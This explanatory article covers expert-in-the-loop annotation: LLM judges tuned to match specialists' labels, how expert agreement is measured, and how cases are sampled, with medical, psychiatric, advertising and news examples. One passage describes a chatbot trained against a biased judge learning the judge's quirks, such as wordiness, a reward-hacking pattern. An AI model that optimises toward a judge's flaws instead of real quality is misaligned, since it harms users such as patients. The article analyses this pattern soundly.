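# Expert-in-the-loop annotation: models trained to give the labels experts would give

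## What an expert-in-the-loop annotation system is

An expert-in-the-loop annotation system labels cases the way specialists would when there are too few specialists to look at each one. Specialists such as physicians, lawyers or foreign-policy analysts first judge a limited set of cases. Developers train or adjust an AI model to give the same verdicts, then run it on the remaining cases. The specialists check the model's work and decide the cases it should not decide alone. The cases are often the outputs of other AI systems, such as a chatbot's answers to patients. The model that labels them is usually a large language model, the same kind of system that wrote them.

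An expert label is a specialist's judgment of one case, given as a score, a category or a choice between two answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. An annotator model is a model trained or instructed to give the label an expert would give. An AI judge is an annotator model that labels the outputs of other AI systems.

### Why experts cannot grade everything

For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing AI systems), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to grade work from their own occupations. Each grader saw a realistic assignment with its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by people and some by models. A single comparison took over an hour on average. The team collected nine comparisons per task for each model, across 220 tasks. At an hour each, evaluating one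 model takes nearly 2,000 hours of professional time, roughly a working year. An appendix reports that the first review took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. The researchers based the dollar figure on median wages, which they think are too low for people this experienced.

A chatbot's answers are shorter than that, but there are many more of them. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from six clinicians at a Rwandan district hospital, who earned about $9.17 per response. At that rate, a clinic whose chatbot gave 10,000 answers a month would pay about $92,000 a month to have one clinician rate each answer. Williams and colleagues point out that the checking has to continue after launch, because a language model can answer a question safely today and unsafely next week.

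A model's verdict costs far less than an expert's. The most expensive AI judge in the Rwandan comparison cost about 12 cents a response. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, physicians received about 11,000 yen per case for a planned hour of writing and reviewing, while 30,780 verdicts from one AI judge cost $28.70, or under a tenth of a cent each. The physicians and the model did different jobs, so these prices aren't directly comparable, but they show why developers want scarce experts to set the standard and a cheap model to apply it.

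### The loop in a clinic's chatbot

Suppose the clinic with 10,000 answers a month performs surgery, and its chatbot answers patients' questions before and after their operations. Mayo Clinic has tested an AI judge on a chatbot much like this one, and *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) supplies the detail for most of the steps.

The physicians begin by deciding what counts as a good answer. At Mayo, they first asked whether the patient's message was about a topic the chatbot was meant to handle, such as fasting, medication or expected symptoms. If it was, the answer had to be accurate, relevant, safe and consistent with the clinic's approved educational material, or send the patient to emergency care if a listed warning sign appeared. If the message was about insurance or was only a thank-you, the chatbot was supposed to decline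 or redirect. Sending someone to emergency care unnecessarily also counted as an error, a rule that a software team working alone might not have thought of.

Then the physicians label a limited set of answers. For development, two Mayo physicians asked the chatbot 132 invented questions, many chosen to test borderline cases, and classified its replies. For the test, pairs of physicians classified 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients, without seeing each other's verdicts. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. Their final verdict became the reference label, which developers treat as correct when they train or test an annotator model.

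Next, a model has to reproduce the labels. The Mayo team wrote the physicians' rules into a prompt, the instructions that a language model receives with each case. They compared the model's labels with the physicians' on the 132 development questions, revised the prompt where the two differed, and stopped changing it before the test. The clinic in the example could do the same or fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, here the physicians' labelled answers. The annotator model then labels the rest of the month's 10,000 answers.

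The physicians then label a random sample of the same answers, called the audit sample, to find out how often the model errs and in which direction. The most common disagreement at Mayo was over answers that the physicians had accepted and the model had rejected. There were 50 such answers, and the model had marked half of them down as incomplete or not specific enough. If a clinic found this pattern in an audit, its physicians would have to be the ones to decide whether the model was too strict or they had been too lenient.

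Experts also take over cases when the model's verdict is uncertain or a mistake could hurt someone, which is called escalation. Collaco and colleagues recommend this arrangement but have not yet tried it. They ran their judge on past conversations, and it did not affect anyone's care.

Finally, the physicians revise the benchmark as the standard changes, for example when there is new fasting advice or patients start asking about a new drug. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* that an unchanged judge will gradually match human labels less well as guidelines, users' expectations and the chatbot change. If developers replace the judge's underlying model with a newer one, they also have to check again how well its labels match human ones.

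### The aim, in one company's words

Robbie Goldfarb, a co-founder of Forum AI who had worked on trust and safety at Meta, made the case for such systems in the company's 2025 post *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data*. He wrote that Forum AI had developed systems that "mirror expert annotation with high precision at scale" and would eventually have a large family of fine-tuned models of expert judgment. Experts would then have time to define benchmarks and discuss recommendations alongside the technical teams, where decisions get made, instead of labeling thousands of responses out of sight. A companion post, *Expert-in-the-Loop*, adds the economic argument that highly skilled experts are scarce, expensive and busy.

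This is a company's account of its own product. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, the firm charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and also provides data for training them, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that a model can stand in for an expert. Goldfarb's post gives no agreement figures to support "high precision". The claim about freed time is plausible. Collaco and colleagues expect physicians at Mayo to make a similar shift from reviewing everything to deciding the hard cases, but they say future studies should measure the effect on physicians' workload. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical research, describes the more modest aim of making evaluation cheap enough to do at a scale that allows routine monitoring, with clinician review still in place.

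### Three constructions that share a name

Descriptions such as "expert-aligned judge" cover at least three different constructions, and expert labels play a different part in each.

Fine-tuning an annotator uses experts' labels to change the model itself. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee et al., 2026) fine-tunes an openly available language model on scores that physicians had given to diagnoses, treatment plans and clinical notes. Between 2 and 46 cases per task were enough, though a single case could include dozens of scored responses. The resulting model, PrecepTron, gives the score those physicians would probably have given, so its scores also reflect anything peculiar to that group.

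A general model with an expert rubric gets no such training. Experts write the criteria, and the model receives them in its prompt. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote separate criteria for each medical conversation, and a language model marks each criterion as met or unmet. *PRBench* (2025) applies the same method to other kinds of professional reasoning. Expert labels are used only to check the model's grading. *PRBench* compared how two experts and several models graded the same answers on 101 tasks, found that most of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and picked one that was cheap to run.

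The Mayo judge belongs to neither group. Its developers left the underlying model unchanged and revised the prompt until the verdicts matched the physicians' labels. Software can also revise the prompt. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an optimiser used 20 human-scored samples to build worked examples for the prompt. Average agreement on 10 other samples rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match, but 10 samples are very few for a reliable estimate.

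Revising a rubric without expert labels may achieve little. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the rubric clauses on which five AI judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. On one of three test sets, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Judges that come to agree with each other more may therefore be no closer to the experts.

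The border between training and prompting is not sharp, because training in the technical sense can be applied to something that works like a prompt. Janusko and colleagues left their models unchanged and used 9,615 chatbot replies with human ratings to train a string of 32 vectors, numerical stand-ins for words, that goes before the written prompt.

Buckley and colleagues compared all three constructions using one base model and the same physicians' scores. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points over the rubric alone. Adjusted prompts raised agreement on some tasks and lowered it on others. On patient-management cases, an automatically optimised prompt lowered it from 72% to 63%. I would not read this as a general ranking, because the study used a single mid-sized model and the Mayo team got good results from prompt changes on a task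 with tighter rules.

Forum AI's own posts show how hard it can be to tell the categories apart. Goldfarb wrote of fine-tuned models, while a later post, *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, describes judges that are calibrated until they match experts' evaluations and reasoning, rather than "simply trained on their output labels". That sounds closer to the Mayo approach, but the post doesn't specify whether the calibration changes the model or only its instructions.

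### Labelling, scoring and training

The same annotator model can serve three purposes, and a mistake does different damage in each.

Sometimes researchers need the labels themselves, as when they have to sort thousands of conversations before they can report a finding. The annotator model's errors then become part of the finding. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, a model coded thousands of exchanges and gave 21.9% of the responses the top rating, ready for patients. On a validation sample, two rheumatologists agreed closely with each other and gave the top rating far more often than the model did, so the true figure is probably higher.

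When a model judges other models, to compare them or hold them to a pass mark, the result can depend on which judge is used. Buckley and colleagues gave three leading commercial models the same rubric and the same responses to a set of diagnostic cases. The average scores were 74%, 59% and 57%, so a developer could gain 15 points by switching judges. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their ranking, but a judge can be harsher on some models than on others. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on an OpenAI model, matched experts less well on the work of strong OpenAI models. Such scores also reach the public. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported that Forum AI used its own model, built with expert input, to grade four major chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions.

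An AI judge's verdicts can also be used to train the system it judges. The judge then serves as a reward model, a model whose scores steer another model's training toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose the clinic's judge slightly favours long answers, as several judges in the Rwandan study did. If it is used only for scoring, it overrates a wordy chatbot, but as a reward model it makes the chatbot wordier, because training pushes toward whatever raises the score, whether or not a physician would care about it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which trained an AI facilitator for group discussions, says that optimising against an unaligned judge "installs the judge's biases as explicit policy".

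An AI judge can also agree with experts well on one criterion and poorly on another. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubric scores as rewards and compared AI judges with expert annotators on 100 samples. Agreement was 78 to 84% on whether an answer addressed its requirements, but only 50 to 66% on whether its execution was clear. When the facilitator project found a mismatch, the researchers went back to the human labels and found that annotators had considered the state of the discussion before judging any intervention. They then added that step to the judge's rubric.

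## How far experts agree and how agreement is measured

Suppose two physicians label the same chatbot answers and disagree on a quarter of them. A model that copied the first physician perfectly would still contradict the second on a quarter of the answers, and more training wouldn't help. Because a model cannot reliably match experts who disagree with each other, developers need to measure the experts' agreement before they can say how well the model should do.

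Experts often agree less than an outsider would expect. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of HealthBench's criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

A model can agree with a panel's average more closely than the members agree with each other, because averaging cancels some of their individual quirks. This closer agreement is useful only if someone would defend the average as a standard.

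### Agreement on categories

Raw agreement is the share of cases that two people label the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead badly when most cases deserve the same label.

Take two experts who each check 100 answers, passing 90 and failing 10. They give the same verdict on 86, which sounds good. But two people who passed 90% of the answers at random, without reading them, would both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the experts covered:

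kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The agreement score is only 0.22 because the experts mostly failed different answers. Each failed ten, but only three were the same. They both passed 83 answers and split over the other 14. If the purpose is to catch bad answers, 0.22 describes their agreement better than 86% does.

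Kappa also has a drawback, because it depends on the mix of cases. If the same experts had each passed half the answers and still agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.72. HealthBench falls between these examples. Its physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so chance would produce about 65% agreement. With a disagreement rate of 22.5%, kappa is roughly estimated at a little under 0.4.

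Some influential work reports only raw agreement, with no correction for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how AI evaluations report reliability, cites OpenAI's early work on training models from human preferences. In that work, 40 contractors ranked model outputs, and the researchers reported 72 to 77% agreement.

Macro-F1 is another way to handle lopsided labels. It treats one expert's labels as the reference and computes an F1 score for each category. The score combines the share of the second expert's labels in that category that match the reference with the share of the reference cases in that category that the second expert found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The two experts above score 0.92 on passes and 0.30 on failures, for a macro-F1 of 0.61. HealthBench's physicians scored between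 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation.

### Agreement on scores

In its basic form, kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5, so researchers who collect scores on a scale tend to use other statistics.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than from the raters. It has two versions, which are easy to confuse. The single-rater ICC measures the reliability of one expert's score, and the averaged ICC measures the reliability of the panel's mean score, which is always more reliable. If the single-rater ICC is r and there are k raters, the averaged ICC is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) had three readers score the organisation of Korean essays, with a single-rater ICC of 0.621 and an averaged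 ICC of 0.831. The single-rater figure applies when a developer collects one expert label per case.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the cases. It works with any number of raters and can count near misses as partial agreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used it to measure agreement about answers from a chatbot that handles students' questions about university policy. The same three raters reached an alpha of 0.894 on whether answers stuck to the source documents but only 0.687 on whether they were correct, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was lower on both questions because it treated adjacent scores as full disagreement.

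By common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent, while an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. These cut-offs can be misleading when the cases are very similar. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had a single-rater ICC of 0.82 on the main measure. Alpha was negative for four of the models, even though the raters agreed on those models most. Their scores had almost no real variation, so the few stray differences dominated the statistic.

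### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested whether specialists agree on a task where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users about suicide, self-harm, psychosis, addiction, ADHD and other problems, varying the problem's severity and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered 90 messages each. Three certified psychiatrists then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

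Before scoring, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on examples and discussing where they differed. After scoring, each was interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes. The table shows single-rater ICC, alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
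| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

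Every ICC is in the poor range. Averaging the three psychiatrists raises the figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is fair at best.

The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, but most on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, where an error could do the most damage. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the scores from the panel's mean. It was 0.602 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale.

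The boundaries factor covers whether a response is clear about what an AI system can and cannot do and recommends professional help when needed. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, or 92%. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

In the interview, C explained the low scores. C gave a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised how few responses did. C thought the reminder essential because the model could not know how isolated a user was or what care was available to them. A was satisfied if a response made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

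The three experts also described different priorities. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and usually rated safe responses well even if they offered little therapy. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe response could fail by being so cold that the user closed the chat. C put cultural context first, since advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

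### Is the disagreement principled?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better calibration would not remove the disagreement. The boundaries scores do rule out carelessness, because nobody gives 332 responses the same score by accident, and C's stated rule explains the pattern. But the scores would look the same if two people consistently read a badly worded scale differently.

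The wording of the scale is a problem. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Neither description fits a response that suggests seeing a therapist, offers no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI. C scored it on the missing disclaimer, and A on the fact that it didn't overstep. On the wording alone, C's score is easier to defend, because a 4 requires the role statement.

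Splitting the factor into separate questions about the disclaimer and overstepping would probably have closed much of the gap. The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, which is a question of values, but a benchmark's designers could settle that question once in the rubric instead of leaving each rater to decide it 360 times. HealthBench gives some support for this approach, since it used narrow yes-or-no criteria and consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels.

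C's harm scores also count against the interpretation that C had one coherent outlook, unless the psychiatrists used a scale that ran opposite to the published rubric. Jafari and colleagues base that interpretation on C finding the responses both more harmful and less adequate than the others did, and they treat C's high harm scores as meaning more harm. In their rubric, however, a 5 on severity means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would make C the rater who saw the least harm.

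The negative alpha on boundaries shows that the psychiatrists had different standards, but not that they ranked the responses in opposite orders. A fixed gap between raters is enough to push alpha below zero. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but C's scores hardly varied, so they could not have fallen as A's rose.

Restricted range matters most for the two harm factors. Their average scores all lie between 3.94 and 4.78, so most responses looked fairly safe to everyone, which left little variation for the ICC to measure. The low ICCs for harm therefore probably understate how much the psychiatrists agreed. Restricted range cannot explain the gaps of 1.69 points on boundaries and 1.24 on empathy.

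Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so we don't know how closely they would have agreed with their own scores a month later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Without a retest, Jafari and colleagues cannot tell whether a psychiatrist's scores reflect a lasting philosophy or ordinary inconsistency. The interviews help, but people who explain their scores afterwards can make them sound more principled than they were.

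The panel was also small, with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and one person's rule produced the most striking result. Jafari and colleagues therefore call their finding an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The psychiatrists had only ninety minutes to agree on eight five-point scales, and the paper acknowledges that more calibration might have helped. But Jafari and colleagues worry that with enough discussion, experts would start to conform and their labels would no longer be independent judgments.

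The psychiatrists were rating single messages, so they had to imagine the person behind each one, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people. Psychiatrists disagree even when they see the patient in person. In the field trials for the current American diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28. But missing information seems to increase disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-specified cases should therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

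Agreement rose in a second mental-health project, VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a first trial with 15 clinicians, in which pairs gave matching ratings 36 to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The developers then planned more explicit training. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) covers a later version. Six trained clinicians, three to a conversation, rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, and reached an alpha of 0.77.

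Their rubric also covers the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI gets the rating "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", which gives clinicians a rule to apply even if their own view is stricter or more lenient.

This is the best evidence that psychiatric disagreement isn't fixed, but it has limits. All six raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback after every 30 conversations, so some of the agreement may reflect a view shared within the company. The conversations ran to as many as 20 turns, which gave the raters more information, and varied widely in quality, which gave the statistic more variation to measure. The two trials differed from each other and from the psychiatrists' task in so many ways that nobody can say how much the form itself contributed. At least one clinician still dissented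 in a quarter of the judgments. The most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

The psychiatrists' disagreement was therefore real and partly about values, but the study does not rule out that a better rubric could have limited it. Jafari and colleagues would rather keep the competing views in the data than average them.

### What separates high agreement from low

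Results from other fields run from near-unanimity to figures not much better than the psychiatrists'.

In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional assignments, three experts graded AI-produced work on 50 tasks against lists of pass-or-fail criteria. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored physicians' and models' reports on 60 outpatient cases. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) had three graders award partial credit to models' answers to university exam questions on German tax law. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer.

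The published figures are not directly comparable, because the Chinese-medicine study reports the reliability of the average of five specialists' scores. The last column converts those figures to the reliability of a single rater, using the formula given earlier.

| Task | Published figure | For one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail checks of professional work | Fleiss' kappa 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Suicide-risk conversations, 30-item form | Alpha 0.77 | 0.77 |
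| Chinese-medicine cases: Western diagnosis, all reports | ICC 0.940 (mean of five) | about 0.76 |
| Western diagnosis, physicians' reports only | ICC 0.824 (mean of five) | about 0.48 |
| Prescription, physicians' reports only | ICC 0.668 (mean of five) | about 0.29 |
| Partial credit in German tax law | ICC 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Appraisal of research papers | Alpha 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Psychiatrists' scores of chatbot responses | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.087 to 0.295 |

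The rows report different statistics, so small gaps between them mean little. The large gaps depend less on the profession than on how much of the judgment someone has made in advance. For each MKA task, an expert spent three to eight hours solving the problem and writing the criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion gives the expected value, tolerance or property, so graders only have to check, for example, whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. The 99.8% therefore measures agreement on whether work meets the criteria. It would be just as high if the expert who wrote them had been wrong about what a good report needs, so it doesn't show whether experts agree on what the criteria should be.

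The Chinese-medicine specialists could also check against the diagnoses and prescriptions from the patients' actual care. Agreement was higher on diagnosis than on prescription, perhaps because two reasonable prescriptions can differ in many ways. A reference answer isn't always enough to produce agreement, though. The tax graders had a full model solution and still gave identical scores on only 3 of the 20 statements that all three marked. They had to decide how much an incomplete legal argument was worth, which they could not determine from the solution.

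Agreement also depends on which cases are chosen. Wind and colleagues deliberately favoured statements to which an automated grader had given partial credit, so their 0.367 describes mostly borderline material, and an estimate from only 20 statements is imprecise. Some of the Chinese-medicine reports were very poor. One model gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, including to a patient with kidney disease and another with metastatic breast cancer. Specialists easily agree that such answers are bad, which raises the ICC. When they scored only physicians' reports, the single-rater figure for Western diagnosis fell from about 0.76 to 0.48, and the figure for prescriptions was lower than the one for tax law.

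In pathology, too, experts agree less on the harder cases within a single task. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. The clinic's physicians would therefore need to measure their agreement separately for each criterion, using ordinary answers from their own chatbot and enough close calls. If they mainly rated obviously good and obviously terrible answers, they could get an excellent ICC and still not know whether they agree on the cases where they want a model's help.

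## Choosing the cases and collecting the expert's reasons

The clinic's physicians need close calls to label, and a random sample won't contain many. If most of the chatbot's 10,000 answers a month are fine, a few hundred random ones will mostly show a model what a fine answer looks like. In active learning, a model picks the cases whose labels would probably teach it most, and people label only those. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of the field, describes systems in which language models now write new cases as well as pick them, and supply some of the labels.

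### Google's search for confusing advertisements

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising team used active learning to detect unsafe ads, with clickbait as the example. Fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait, so a random sample of 400 ads would contain fewer than four clickbait ads on average.

The team starts with a language model that has had no special training. Given a prompt that describes clickbait, the model labels a very large pool of ads but misses much of the clickbait. Software then groups similar ads into clusters, with separate clusters for ads labelled clickbait and ads labelled benign. Some clickbait clusters overlap with benign ones because the model has given similar ads opposite labels. The software takes the closest pairs with opposite labels from each overlap and sends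 them to experts. If there are too many pairs for the budget, it prioritises those that cover more of the pool.

The team randomly splits the experts' labels into two sets. It fine-tunes the model on one set and uses the other to calculate two kappas, one between the experts and one between the experts and the model. The team then repeats the cycle with the improved model until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until its agreement stops rising.

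Krause and Chang tested this on two small versions of Google's Gemini model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels per task. The expert-labelled training sets had about 250 ads for the harder task and 400 to 450 for the simpler one. All the figures in the table are kappas.

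| Who is compared with the experts | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65% when trained on a few hundred examples instead of 100,000. The smaller model barely changed, so good labels don't help much if the model can't learn the distinction. No model agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and even the best model agreed with them slightly less than the crowd workers did.

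The method saves expert time, but less than the headline figure suggests, because the experts also labelled about 150 ads for evaluation on the harder task and 250 on the simpler one, and two experts rated each ad.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from active learning. The two training sets differed in who labelled the ads, how the team chose them, and how much clickbait they contained (about 5% in the crowd's set and 40% in the experts'). A third model, trained on a few hundred random ads with expert labels, would have helped separate these effects, but Krause and Chang don't report one.

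They add that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa with each other is above about 0.8. They base this on experience and give no data for it. On their own harder task, kappa was 0.78 and expert labels still showed a clear gain, so 0.8 is better read as a rule of thumb than as a strict cutoff. The reasoning is sound, though. Random mistakes partly cancel out across 100,000 labels, but with 250 each mistake matters far more, and the method picks ads that people are likely to mislabel. By this standard, the psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses agreed far too little to supply a small training set.

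### Why the hard cases make a poor test

A set of borderline cases can train a model well and still give a very inaccurate estimate of its overall error rate. Suppose 500 of the clinic's 10,000 answers are borderline, and the model mislabels 30% of those and 1% of the rest. It makes 150 mistakes on the borderline answers and 95 on the others, for an overall error rate of about 2.5%. Testing it only on borderline answers would give an estimate of 30%.

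The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose patients start asking about a new drug, and the model passes every answer about it, including some dangerous ones. Because all these answers have the same label, there are no opposite pairs among them, so the software sends none to the physicians and none end up in the test. A search for conflicting labels misses mistakes like these, which the model makes consistently.

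Google's evaluation ads came from the same borderline pairs as its training ads, so the kappas in the table measure performance on confusing ads, not on live traffic. The comparison may also favour the models trained on expert labels, since they were trained on the same kind of ads as those in the test. Krause and Chang write that larger models in production have kept or improved their quality with up to 10,000 times less data, but they give no figures for those systems.

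A developer can still concentrate on risky cases and get an unbiased estimate, provided that every case has a known chance of selection above zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes such a system at Pinterest. The company wants to know what share of the views on its platform go to content that breaks a given rule. Each day it draws a random sample in which widely seen and risky items have a higher chance of selection, and a language model that Pinterest checks against trusted labels then labels the sample. To undo the tilt, the standard method divides each violation by its chance of selection:

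estimated rate = (1 / N) × the sum of 1 / p over the violations found

N is the number of cases in the whole pool, and p is the chance that the sample would include that particular case.

At the clinic, a model might flag 1,000 of the 10,000 answers as risky. The physicians label one in five of those and one in 50 of the remaining 9,000, for a total of 380 answers. If they find 20 bad answers in the risky group and two among the rest, each of the 20 stands for five answers and each of the two stands for 50. The estimate is 20 × 5 + 2 × 50 = 200 bad answers, or 2%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 22 out of 380, or almost 6%. Weighting can't correct Google's selection, because an ad far from any conflicting pair has no chance of being selected.

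### Forum AI's topic map and interviews

Judging whether a chatbot has described a war fairly takes more background than labeling an ad, which an expert can often do at a glance. A label of "biased" also explains little without the expert's reasons. Forum AI therefore puts more effort into deciding which topics need an expert, which expert to ask, and how to record the reasons.

Forum AI sorts news into a hierarchy: broad fields such as geopolitics, narrower fields such as global conflicts, narratives such as the war between Russia and Ukraine, and individual stories. It also separates the kinds of label: bias, missing context, editorial significance and source credibility. It can then test how far each kind of label carries over to neighbouring topics. Forum AI reports that judgments of bias carry over well within a field like global conflicts, while editorial significance has to be labelled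 narrative by narrative. A few experts can therefore cover bias broadly, and the remaining expert time can go to significance.

This is plausible, because loaded language probably looks similar in coverage of two different wars, while deciding whether a development matters requires knowledge of the particular war. But Forum AI doesn't report how many labels it collected, how it tested them or how much accuracy fell when it moved from one topic to another, so it's unclear whether "work well" means that the loss was small or only that it was tolerable.

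*How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* explains that Forum AI chooses its panel partly for public reputation and variety of background. The company then matches individual experts to cases. It keeps profiles of their work history, publications, life experiences and affiliations, and uses a language model to search these for relevant knowledge. In one case, the profiles led the company to ask economists about the trade implications of a meeting between Trump and Putin. Forum AI also gives experts more of the kind of work on which they have proved most accurate. That makes sense for factual claims, but it is harder to say what accuracy means for bias, because the reference label has to come from other experts. If accuracy means agreement with the panel, experts who disagree with the panel will get fewer cases.

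The interviews come in two rounds. In the first, staff interview experts at length, asking what a good answer to a hard political question looks like and how they would analyze a chatbot's response. For bias, an expert might check the sources for conflicts of interest, look for what the account leaves out, and break it into factual claims to check one at a time. Staff turn these steps into criteria. In the second round, experts apply the criteria to real chatbot responses while staff note where the wording is unclear and where two people applying it in good faith reach different verdicts. Forum AI then revises the criteria, measures agreement and repeats the process until the results match what the experts would have concluded on their own. It calibrates its AI judges only after that, using the verdicts and the recorded reasoning.

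The psychiatrists' study is a good argument for asking raters for their reasons early, because the researchers heard about one rater's disclaimer rule only after the scoring was over.

Returning to the experts in each round also avoids the problem in *Agreement Without Alignment*, where only the AI judges' own disagreements guided the revisions. Disagreement can show which clause needs work, but someone still has to decide what the clause should require. If Forum AI tests each new version on the same responses, though, the criteria may come to fit those responses and work less well on others. Testing the final version on responses that nobody used during the revisions would show whether this has happened.

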